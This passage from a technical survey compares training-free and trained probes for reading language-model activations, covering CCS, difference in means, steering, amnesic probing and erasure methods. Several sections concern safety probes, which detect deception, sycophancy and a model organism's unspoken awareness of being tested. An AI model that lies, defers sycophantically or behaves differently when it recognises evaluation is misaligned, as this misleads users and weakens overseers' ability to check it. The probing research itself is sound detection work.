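Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds its direction without labels marking which statements are true, but it does fit a probe by optimisation. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) use it to read whether a model represents a statement as true. They complete each yes-no question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then subtract the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions,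 so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimises the average of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. For $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

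Burns and colleagues run the optimiser ten times from different starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. The learning rate, the seed and the selection rule therefore affect the resulting probe, as they do for other trained probes. EleutherAI, a research group, reports that results vary widely between runs and that finding a good probe may take many attempts.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that for any yes-no feature of the questions, some probe with the lowest possible loss reports that feature. A probe's starting weights can therefore strongly affect which feature it finds. To test this, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews and trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy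 instead of the review's sentiment, while others did not.

A training-free counterpart subtracts the normalised "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each of the same pairs, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and splits the scores at zero. The result is repeatable because this direction doesn't depend on a seed, but it still isn't a measurement of truth, since the direction also picked out "Banana" and "Shed". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying problem, which is that after normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

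Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues try both assignments on the test set and report the higher accuracy, so their evaluation uses labels even though the search for the direction does not. The reported accuracy can therefore never fall below 50%.

Zhang and McCoy (2026) describe a partly training-free method in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They train an encoder to reproduce a network's activations from a description of the input, such as which noun is the subject. They then calculate a probe's weights from the encoder's weights, without training the probe itself.

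### The choices that remain

Without training, there is no learning rate, and usually no seed. The experimenter still has to make most of the other choices that affect a probe:

- Prompts: Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the prompts for the same behaviours. The resulting mean differences pointed in distinct directions, although they worked about equally well for steering.
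- Examples: a few unusual texts can shift a class average, and a single mislabelled one can mislead a nearest-neighbour rule.
- Layer and pooling: both raise the same problems as they do for a trained probe.
- Normalisation: CCS subtracts a separate average for each answer, the discriminant rescales by the covariance, and the logit lens needs a rescaling step before the output matrix.
- Threshold: the midpoint between two class averages is a sensible default only if the classes vary about equally, both kinds of error matter equally, and new data have the same midpoint.
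- Distance measure: DirectProbe uses ordinary straight-line distance, but Zhou and Srikumar (2023), in *METAPROBE*, say that other measures may reveal different geometry.

Whether perturbed masking beats a trivial baseline depends on the distance measure and the algorithm that builds the tree. On 1,000 English sentences, Wu and colleagues compared BERT's activations and correctly identified the word that each word depends on in 41.7% of cases. Accuracy fell to 34.1% when they compared the probabilities BERT gave to the hidden word, and to 33.2% when they compared activations but used a different tree-building algorithm. Always picking the next word in the sentence, which doesn't require the network, scores 35.0%, so only the first version beats this baseline.

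## How training-free methods compare with trained probes

The cleanest way to compare a training-free method with a trained probe is to give both the same activations and labelled examples, so that only the fitting differs. In studies that come close to this, neither is consistently better. Which one looks better often depends on which tokens the activations come from, which examples are used, and whether the experimenter wants to detect a property or change it.

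### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared five probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Four of them use either difference in means or logistic regression, each applied to either the last token or the average of all tokens. The fifth learns attention weights over tokens along with its direction. For each behaviour, all five used the same layer and training examples, and the experimenters tested them on new datasets without refitting.

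They used two tests for deception. In AI Liar, with 54 examples, the assistant's reply is the same word for word in both classes, and only the situation described beforehand makes it a lie. In Roleplaying, with 742 examples, the assistant plays a character with a reason to lie, and the two replies differ. The high-stakes test uses 2,984 real conversations. In the sycophancy test, a mathematics professor states the answer to a sum, and the assistant either defers to a wrong answer or gives the right one. These are the AUROCs:

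| Test data | Difference in means, last token | Logistic regression, last token | Difference in means, all tokens | Logistic regression, all tokens | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.959 | 0.818 | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.669 | 0.554 | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

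Difference in means has the highest score in two rows and logistic regression in the other two. When the probes read only the last token, difference in means is ahead on all four tests, though by just 0.001 on high stakes. When they average over tokens, logistic regression is ahead on three of the four. A study that tried only one pooling rule could therefore have found either method better, depending on the rule it used.

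Overfitting may explain part of this. The deception probes had only about 490 training examples for 4,096 coordinates, so logistic regression could fit chance patterns in single activations. Difference in means has its largest leads on the two last-token deception tests (0.141 and 0.115). Averaging over tokens would remove some of the noise. The other two behaviours had at least 2,000 training examples each.

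The 95% intervals for the two all-token probes overlap on Roleplaying but not on high stakes, where logistic regression's lead is clearer. That lead is far larger on held-out data from the training dataset than on the real conversations. At a 1% false-positive rate, logistic regression caught 86.2% of high-stakes requests in the held-out data, compared with 39.8% for difference in means. On the real conversations, logistic regression caught 5.1% and difference in means caught 2.3%, so neither probe would have been useful at that threshold.

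The experimenters chose each layer with a difference-in-means probe, which may have put the trained probes at a disadvantage. They also acknowledge that the sycophancy probes might simply detect agreement with the user. In the training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a professor who is right. A probe that detected agreement and nothing else would tie on those and win against the rest, for an AUROC of

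$$0.71 \times 1 + 0.29 \times 0.5 = 0.855.$$

All five probes beat this figure on familiar topics, scoring 0.928 to 0.976. On the arithmetic test they scored 0.802 to 0.879, which is about what an agreement detector would get if the test has the same share of correct professors. The difference in means may therefore have the highest score on that test without being any better at detecting sycophancy.

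### A correlation that reverses

In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a shortcut into the training data, then tested on data that kept, removed or reversed it. In one task, probes had to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In training, 95% of singular subjects came in simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of plural ones came in phrases with an added clause, such as "that the father visits". A second task did the same with harmful requests and jailbreak-style wording. Each result is an average over 20 seeds.

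It is easy to work out what difference in means will do with such data. Let $c$ be the change in the average activation caused by a plural subject and $e$ the change caused by the added clause. Then

$$d = c + (0.95 - 0.05)\,e = c + 0.9\,e.$$

If $e$ is much longer than $c$, the direction mostly detects the clause. A probe that detected only the clause would be 95% accurate while the pattern held, 50% without it and 5% after a reversal. These are the measured accuracies in percent, with the shared direction from Karlekar and colleagues' own method, CARE, in the last column:

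| Task and model | Pattern in test data | Difference in means | Logistic regression | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 | Same | 93.3 | 94.4 | 99.7 |
| | None | 50.0 | 63.2 | 89.7 |
| | Reversed | 6.0 | 31.3 | 82.6 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | Same | 94.7 | 94.5 | 91.0 |
| | None | 69.3 | 70.8 | 86.8 |
| | Reversed | 44.0 | 46.5 | 81.5 |

On the grammar task, difference in means behaved almost exactly like a clause detector, and it had the same three accuracies in the two other models tested. Marks and Tegmark had argued that difference in means still gives the direction of a property if other features vary independently of that property, but in this task the other features did not vary independently.

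Logistic regression did better than difference in means under the largest shift in all ten combinations of task, model and layer, including three for detecting toxic text about different social groups. The 5% of exceptions probably helped, because they make the clause vary within each class, and logistic regression, like the linear discriminant, gives less weight to directions that vary within a class. They helped only to a limited extent, since both methods still fell below 50% in all seven combinations with a reversed pattern.

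CARE is also a trained method, but it receives a label for each example's context, such as simple or complex phrasing. It learns one direction that all contexts share and a correction for each context. The better of its two versions, with or without the correction, was on average 23.2 points more accurate than difference in means. Three older methods that also received the context labels scored only 24% to 42% on the reversed GPT-2 test in the table, so the labels alone don't explain CARE's advantage.

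Results were similar on 400 prompts from a separate dataset, WildGuard. Difference in means recognised harmful prompts with 65.2% accuracy, ordinary logistic regression with 65.7%, and CARE's shared direction with 79.7%. Fitting the weights by optimisation therefore added only 0.5 percentage points on this test, while changing the training objective added another 14.

### Detecting and steering

Both studies also used their directions to steer the models, and the mean difference compared better at this. Karlekar and colleagues measured how likely the original continuation was, relative to its opposite, after they changed the activations. A value below 1 means the intervention made the opposite continuation more likely. With the training pattern intact, difference in means had a lower value than logistic regression in all ten combinations, including WildGuard (0.018 versus 0.348).

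A direction can steer a model well without accurately measuring the property. At another GPT-2 layer, the mean difference was 6% accurate on the reversed grammar test but had the best steering value of any method there, 0.31. Karlekar and colleagues therefore judge directions by both test accuracy and steering.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* measured how far steering changed Llama's answer when it was asked whether a text showed a given behaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the full gap between the two classes. For high-stakes conversations, adding twice the difference between the class averages to the activations had an effect of 1.34 for difference in means, 0.68 for the attention probe and 0.32 for logistic regression. The order was the same for deception. For sycophancy, the attention probe steered best, perhaps because the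 two kinds of reply differ only near the end, so averaging over tokens diluted the directions from the other two methods.

These shifts in Llama's judgement seldom appeared in the text it wrote. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the steered replies from 1 to 10, and its ratings for deception and high stakes barely changed on the new datasets. For sycophancy, steering with the mean difference once raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42, at a strength that moved Llama's own judgement in the opposite direction. The replies became much less coherent. A ranking of fitting methods by steering therefore depends on whether the experimenter measures the change in the model's judgement or in its replies.

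### Better examples or better fitting

Training-free and trained methods often differ in the examples they use as well as in how they are fitted. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, make it possible to separate these two differences to some extent. They wanted to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested but does not mention it. Normally no one can check whether this has happened, so they trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then used the symbol as the label.

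Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes from the original model, which had never learned the symbol, and applied them to the copy. Four were difference-in-means directions from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six came from sentences in the original model's reasoning. A language-model judge had marked sentences where the model recognised a test question, an intention to evaluate, or either. For each of these three labels, they fitted both a difference in means and a softmax classifier, which is equivalent to logistic regression when there are two classes.

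The table gives the median AUROC over four sets of test prompts at the position just before the model starts to reason, where the probes worked best.

| Examples | Difference in means | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts (four versions) | 0.45 to 0.56 | Not tested |
| Sentences that recognise a test question | 0.642 | 0.477 |
| Sentences that recognise an intention to evaluate | 0.519 | 0.542 |
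| Sentences that recognise either | 0.661 | 0.635 |

The best probe scored 0.661. It uses the same closed-form calculation as the direction computed from contrasting prompts, which scored only 0.56, so its advantage must come from its examples. The classifier trained on the same examples scored nearly as high. This result does not show that trained probes beat training-free directions.

Fitting also mattered. On sentences about test questions, the two methods differed by 0.165, more than the gap between the best and worst sets of contrasting prompts. The examples also differ in several ways at once. The last row uses about 1,600 sentences from reasoning about realistic questions, while the contrasting prompts come in sets of one to 16 pairs and simply state the situation. All ten probes, including those from contrasting prompts, used labelled sentences to choose their layers.

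None of the ten is a dependable detector. Donnelly and colleagues applied the same layer selection to 12 neutral directions, and the directions' 95th percentile was 0.692, above the best probe's median. The best probe's scores also varied widely between test sets. It scored 0.794 on real user conversations but 0.512 and 0.527 on two sets designed to study evaluation awareness. Its 0.850 on a set of reasoning puzzles may reflect wording, because the first word of each prompt ("Answer" or "Make") is almost enough to predict the symbol (AUROC 0.973).

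### Lenses, clusters and neurons

The same study tested the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that needs no labelled activations. Before applying the output matrix, it multiplies the activation by a matrix $J_\ell$ that approximates the average effect of the later layers, which the logit lens ignores:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Donnelly and colleagues compared the probability the lens gives to words about evaluation with the probability it gives to words about deployment. The median AUROC was 0.717, higher than that of any of the ten probes. But this was the best of 22 ways of reading the lens, picked by its score on the test sets, and the version Anthropic researchers had published earlier scored 0.531. Choosing the words supplied much of the information that a probe gets from labels.

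Training has a clearer advantage when the tuned lens is compared with the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that learning a map for each layer makes the readings less biased and more predictive of the model's final output. The maps are trained to match that output, which is also what the lens is meant to predict, so they need no human labels. The improvement means that early layers contain information about the final prediction in coordinates that the output matrix doesn't decode, though some of it could come from computation that the maps add, as with any trained map.

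DirectProbe's distances between labels also indicated where trained classifiers would make most of their errors. This agreement is less surprising than it would be for a simple average, because DirectProbe, like a trained classifier, fits boundaries that separate the labels.

The best way to rank individual neurons depends on whether the aim is to decode a property or to find what the network uses. Antverg and Belinkov compared Probeless, a training-free method that ranks neurons by differences between class averages, with two rankings from trained probes. One uses the weights of a linear classifier. The other fits Gaussian distributions to the activations and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves its classifier. They compared the rankings across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT.

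Researchers usually test such a ranking by giving the top neurons to the same probe that produced it. This test can't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe, so Antverg and Belinkov paired every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. They also tested each ranking in reverse and added a random one. In some combinations, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with random neurons, or even with its own lowest-ranked neurons, than the linear classifier was with its own top neurons. In others, the linear classifier had a similarly unexpected advantage. The Gaussian classifier also had lower selectivity, so some of its accuracy may have come from memorising words.

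Antverg and Belinkov compared Probeless, a training-free ranking of neurons, with rankings from trained Gaussian and linear probes. With the classifier held fixed, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking was best for large ones. But altering the top neurons in the Probeless ranking affected the model's predictions more than altering those in either trained ranking. Probeless's top neurons also overlapped the most between languages, while the Gaussian ranking's rarely overlapped. A training-free ranking can therefore be worse for building a classifier but better for finding the neurons that affect a network's predictions.

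### One method, 36 prompts

Difference in means looks very reliable because repeating it on the same activations always gives the same direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much that direction changes when the experimenter rewrites the prompts.

Several groups had used difference in means to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. They contrast prompts that describe an evaluation with prompts that describe ordinary use, and test how well the resulting direction separates a standard set of 400 labelled texts. The score is the distance from guessing at the best layer:

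$$\text{score} = \max_\ell \,\lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \rvert$$

The method doesn't specify how to word the prompts. Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use and combined them into 36 pairs. Each description came before the same task text, so only the descriptions could account for a difference between two pairs. Noël scored the 36 resulting directions on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

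Three of the pairs share one description of an evaluation, a trial that human supervisors are watching. They differ only in the description of ordinary use:

| Ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
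| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to write the first pair would conclude that awareness grows with model size, while one who wrote the third would conclude that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between awareness and the logarithm of the number of parameters ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

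Correlations over four models can easily arise by chance, and the smallest model accounts for nearly all of the trend in the third row. Noël therefore split the 400 texts into random halves and recalculated each pair's slope on both. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, or an estimated 0.87 for the full set of texts, so the slopes are mostly repeatable for a given pair of prompts. Noël also repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlations again had both signs, ranging from −0.62 to almost +1 for Qwen3 and from −0.84 to almost +1 for OLMo-2, but more were positive.

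The directions depended much more on the pair of prompts than on the task texts. Two directions computed from the same pair but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. A single task text was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly (0.99), because every text in the set carries the same added descriptions. Collecting more task texts would have made the direction look more precise without making it less dependent on those descriptions.

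Noël did not train probes on the 36 pairs. Logistic regression would have learned from the same descriptions, so there is little reason to expect training to remove the problem.

### Where the variation comes from

Noël also calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from each source, using a technique from psychological testing called generalizability theory. Suppose model A scores 0.1 with both of two prompts and model B scores 0.3 with both. All the variation then comes from differences between the models. If model A instead scores 0.1 with the first prompt and 0.3 with the second, while model B scores 0.3 and 0.1, both models average 0.2, and so do both prompts. All the variation then comes from the interaction between model and prompt, meaning that the prompts rank the models differently.

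The real scores were much closer to the second case. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models explained only 0.8% of the variance. The smallest model scored highest on 11 of the 36 pairs, and the largest scored highest on 14.

These shares determine how well a study can rank models. Let $V$ be the variance due to the model, $P$ the interaction between model and prompt, $Q$ the interaction between model and test items, and $U$ the remainder. A study with $k$ prompts and $n$ blocks of items then has

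$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V}{V + \dfrac{P}{k} + \dfrac{Q}{n} + \dfrac{U}{kn}}$$

where 1 would be perfect and 0.8 is a common standard. For a typical study with one pair of prompts, Noël estimates 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, because they do nothing to reduce the prompt term. Unlimited prompts, with the items left as they were, would raise it to 0.541. If models really differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine pairs of prompts would be enough to reach 0.8.

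A separate breakdown of the variance added choices that published descriptions of the method leave out, such as which layers to search, whether to skip blank tokens, whether to cut long prompts short and which characters mark the end of a line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method that all fit the published description. The choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. At one point in the project, changing only the line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result. Trained probes read activations through the same steps, so these choices can affect them too.

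The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from four models in one family. In the repeats on Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the share due to the model was again small, but the reliability for a single pair of prompts ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the sets of models.

One could object that Noël created this variation by writing unusually varied prompts. Noël replies that two earlier studies each chose one wording in good faith and reported correlations of opposite sign, both within the range of Noël's 36. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and almost any published correlation would fall inside it. The two studies also used mostly different models.

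The wording of the prompts is a better answer to the objection. An agent at work, an app's requests and a private chat are all natural descriptions of ordinary use, and any of them could appear in a published study. Noël accepts that 36 designed pairs are not a random sample of what researchers write, so the size of the prompt effect may differ in practice.

### A direction with no content

Even a score that stayed the same with every prompt could measure the wrong thing. To test validity, Noël built directions that could not contain any information about evaluation and scored them in the same way. The starting point was the data that Archit Manek had released with one of the two earlier studies, which consist of 204 questions, each in two versions. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two versions of question $i$, the real direction is the average of $a_i - b_i$. The control flips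 the sign of each difference at random:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

This keeps the questions, the pairing and the layer search but destroys the label. Across four models and two prompt formats, these random directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published score. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, and the random directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

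Random directions can score this well for two reasons. First, the formula ignores the sign of the separation and keeps the best layer, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero. Second, the two classes in the 400 test texts are easy to tell apart. One consists of artificial multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. The classes differ in so many ways that a random direction will often pick up one of the differences.

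The real directions scored at least two standard deviations above the random ones in one of the four models with the first format, and in two other models with the second. The evidence that any particular model represents being tested therefore depended on the format, and the released code does not record which format produced the published scores.

In the other earlier study, Chaudhary and colleagues found a correlation of +0.60 between score and model size across 15 models. This result held up better. When Noël subtracted the part of each score that comes from searching for the best layer, the correlation fell only to +0.56. Noël could not run the stronger control with random directions because it would have required the original prompts and new activations from models with up to 70 billion parameters.

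## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can accurately read information that the network doesn't use, so researchers change the activations to test whether the network uses it. Antverg and Belinkov altered individual neurons, but researchers more commonly delete the direction that the probe found.

### Deleting the probe's direction

Let $\hat w$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The deletion subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

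$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

For example, if $\hat w = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $h = (2,\ 1)$, then $h \cdot \hat w = 2$ and $h' = (0.8,\ -0.6)$. The old probe's weighted sum is zero for $h'$ and for every other altered activation. The experimenter makes this change at one layer, lets the remaining layers run, and measures how far performance falls. A large fall supposedly shows that the network needs the property, and a fall near zero supposedly shows that it does not.

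Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. Performance drops sharply if the later layers read the first copy, but stays the same if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the network could perform the task without $y$.

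This example comes from *Refit the Probe*, in which Jiang tested how often the problem occurs. Each network had to track one of three things through a sequence: whether the number of ones so far was odd (parity), which of six arrangements a series of permutations had produced, or how many brackets were open. Jiang trained five four-layer designs on each task: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks. Jiang used four seeds for each design on each task, for a total of 60 networks.

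Jiang deleted one direction from each network and trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. In one case, Mamba on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Yet deleting one direction cost the networks close to a third of their accuracy on bracket depth, and at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. The small drops are clearly misleading, because the probes predicted the same labels that the networks had learned to output. A network cannot output the parity of a sequence without representing it somewhere. (Another control in the paper lists drops of 19% and 32% for two designs on parity, which are hard to square with the 4.9%.)

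*LEACE* (2023) proves that, after a deletion, linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. For two classes, deleting the direction between their averages makes the averages equal, but deleting a trained probe's direction usually does not. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the classes differed by $(1, 0)$ and the discriminant $(1, -0.8)$ was 80% accurate. Deleting the discriminant leaves the averages 0.62 apart, and a new probe is 59% accurate. After deleting $(1, 0)$ instead, a new probe can only guess.

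### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed to keep deleting directions until no linear probe works. They called the method iterative nullspace projection (INLP), because a probe's nullspace is the set of activations for which its weighted sum is zero:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project every activation onto the probe's nullspace, which deletes the directions the probe reads.
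3. Train a new probe on the result.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

With two classes, each round deletes one direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. With more classes, a round can delete several.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property by erasing it from the last layer, passing the altered activations to the output layer, and counting how many words the model still predicted correctly. As one control, they deleted the same number of random directions, because deleting hundreds of directions harms predictions regardless of what those directions encode. As another, they gave the model the property's true labels and retrained the output layer, to see whether the missing property can account for the damage.

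BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%. These are the results in percent, apart from the number of directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted, of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
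| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing the boundaries did not harm the model. This test covers only the last layer, so BERT may still use them in earlier layers. The first row would look like the strongest evidence of use without the random control, but it is among the weakest, because deleting almost any 738 directions would ruin the model.

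Belinkov contrasts these results with a 2018 study that used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment made the model better at choosing between singular and plural verbs in test sentences, so the probe had found something the model used. The two findings are compatible because a model can use some of the properties that probes detect without using others.

The results also depend on the erasure method. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. This time, random deletion reduced word accuracy more than INLP did, both for grammatical relations (to 4.7%, against 8.7% with INLP) and for the 45 tags (to 4.9%, against 14.6%). Amnesic probing counts damage as evidence of use only if it exceeds the damage from random deletion,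 so neither result is evidence that the model uses these properties.

They then tried two erasers that delete only about one direction per class. Mean projection deletes the difference between each class's average and the average of the rest. LEACE, introduced in the paper of the same name, makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For the 45 tags, word accuracy fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while matched random deletions left it at about 94%. These results strengthened the case that BERT uses these properties, but made the effect appear smaller. Erasing grammatical relations lowered word accuracy by 85 points with INLP and by 7 with LEACE. The figures come from single runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise.

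### Matched random subspaces

Jiang also replaced the one-direction test with INLP and compared each erasure with a random subspace of the same dimension. The score is the share of the network's advantage over guessing that it loses:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

When accuracy on parity falls from 98% to 64%, and chance is 50%, the relative drop is 0.71. The small networks now gave the result they should have given at first. In nine of the ten combinations of a design with the parity or permutation task, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces.

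Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, on the same kinds of tasks and deleted up to 256 of their 768 directions:

| Task | Model | Probe accuracy before and after | Relative drop, INLP | Relative drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.981, 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.980, 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 0.985, 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
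| Bracket depth | Mamba-130M | 0.987, 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The parity results are clear evidence that the model uses what the probe finds, although the drop for Pythia varied widely across the four seeds (standard deviation 0.35). The erasure was also incomplete, since the accuracy of new probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs. Chance on bracket depth is 9%.

The number of deleted directions matters as much as the match. In the small transformer on bracket depth, deleting 100 of 128 directions gave a relative drop of 0.93, but deleting 100 random directions gave 0.59. Deleting 32 directions gave a smaller drop of 0.83, but the gap is far more convincing because deleting 32 random directions gave only 0.04.

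After INLP removed 23 directions at the last layer of one small Mamba network, a new parity probe scored only 0.514, but the network still solved the task as well as before. This is puzzling because little more than a rescaling step and a linear readout should remain after that layer. Either the rescaling made parity readable again, or the new probe missed something that the network's own readout could use.

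### How standardising and ties change the result

Many experimenters standardise activations before training a probe, then have to convert its weights back by dividing each one by its coordinate's standard deviation $\sigma_k$, which inflates the weights of coordinates that hardly vary. Suppose two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe gives both a weight of 1. The converted weights are 0.1 and 10, so the probe's direction points almost entirely along the second coordinate. Deleting that direction removes only about 0.02% of the total variance, so a small drop in the model's performance would be very little evidence about whether the model uses what the probe found.

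Something similar happened with the pretrained Mamba on parity. Its activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, whereas in most cases they varied tens of times as much. Deleting the direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while INLP removed most of it. Jiang disregards results from deleting a single direction when activations vary less than three times as much along it as along a random one.

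Ties between layers can also affect the result of a deletion test. On bracket depth, probes reached an accuracy of 1.000 at several layers, so the choice of best layer depended on how the code broke the tie. For the small Mamba, two seeds selected layer 2, where deletion gave relative drops of 0.12 to 0.14, and two selected layer 3, where it gave 0.000. If the four results had been averaged, this difference would have looked like variation between networks. Jiang instead takes the earliest layer within half a point of the best.

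Even without a tie, the layer where a probe reads best need not be the one where deletion does most harm. Jiang deleted one direction at every layer of the models fine-tuned on bracket depth:

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Relative drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Relative drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.21 |
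| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.01 | 19 | 0.46 |

The largest drops have standard deviations of about 0.2, so their exact sizes are uncertain. The drops also measure how fragile a layer is to losing one direction, which differs from whether the network needs the property. In Mamba's late layers, for example, removing the probe's direction has little effect, but copying a complete layer-22 activation from one sequence into another moved the output 98% of the way to the first sequence's answer. The full activation at that layer therefore almost determines the answer.

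Elazar and colleagues found a similar mismatch with INLP. When they hid the word to be predicted, erasing part-of-speech information harmed the model's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers.

### Deleting correlated features

Comparison with a matched random subspace shows that the deleted directions differ from random ones, but not that they contain only the intended property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the property's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy.

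Suppose a classifier judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and an experimenter wants to know whether it relies on negation words such as "never". The first coordinate of each activation represents negation and the second represents contradiction. The classifier reads only the second. In most examples the two labels agree:

| Negation | Contradiction | Frequency | Activation | After deletion |
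|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Common | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| No | No | Common | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Yes | No | Rare | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| No | Yes | Rare | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ both predict negation perfectly, but the closest examples are 1 unit from the boundary for $(1, 0)$ and 1.41 units away for $(1, 1)$. A probe that maximises this margin therefore learns $(1, 1)$, and logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues long enough. Deleting that direction makes the two common kinds of example identical, so the classifier's accuracy on them falls to chance. The classifier never used negation, but a researcher using amnesic probing would conclude from this drop that it did.

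Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls would detect this. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions would rarely overlap much with either feature, so deleting it would do little harm. Retraining with the negation labels returned would restore perfect accuracy, because negation now predicts contradiction among the examples at (0, 0). Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use the returned labels to make up for the loss of other properties.

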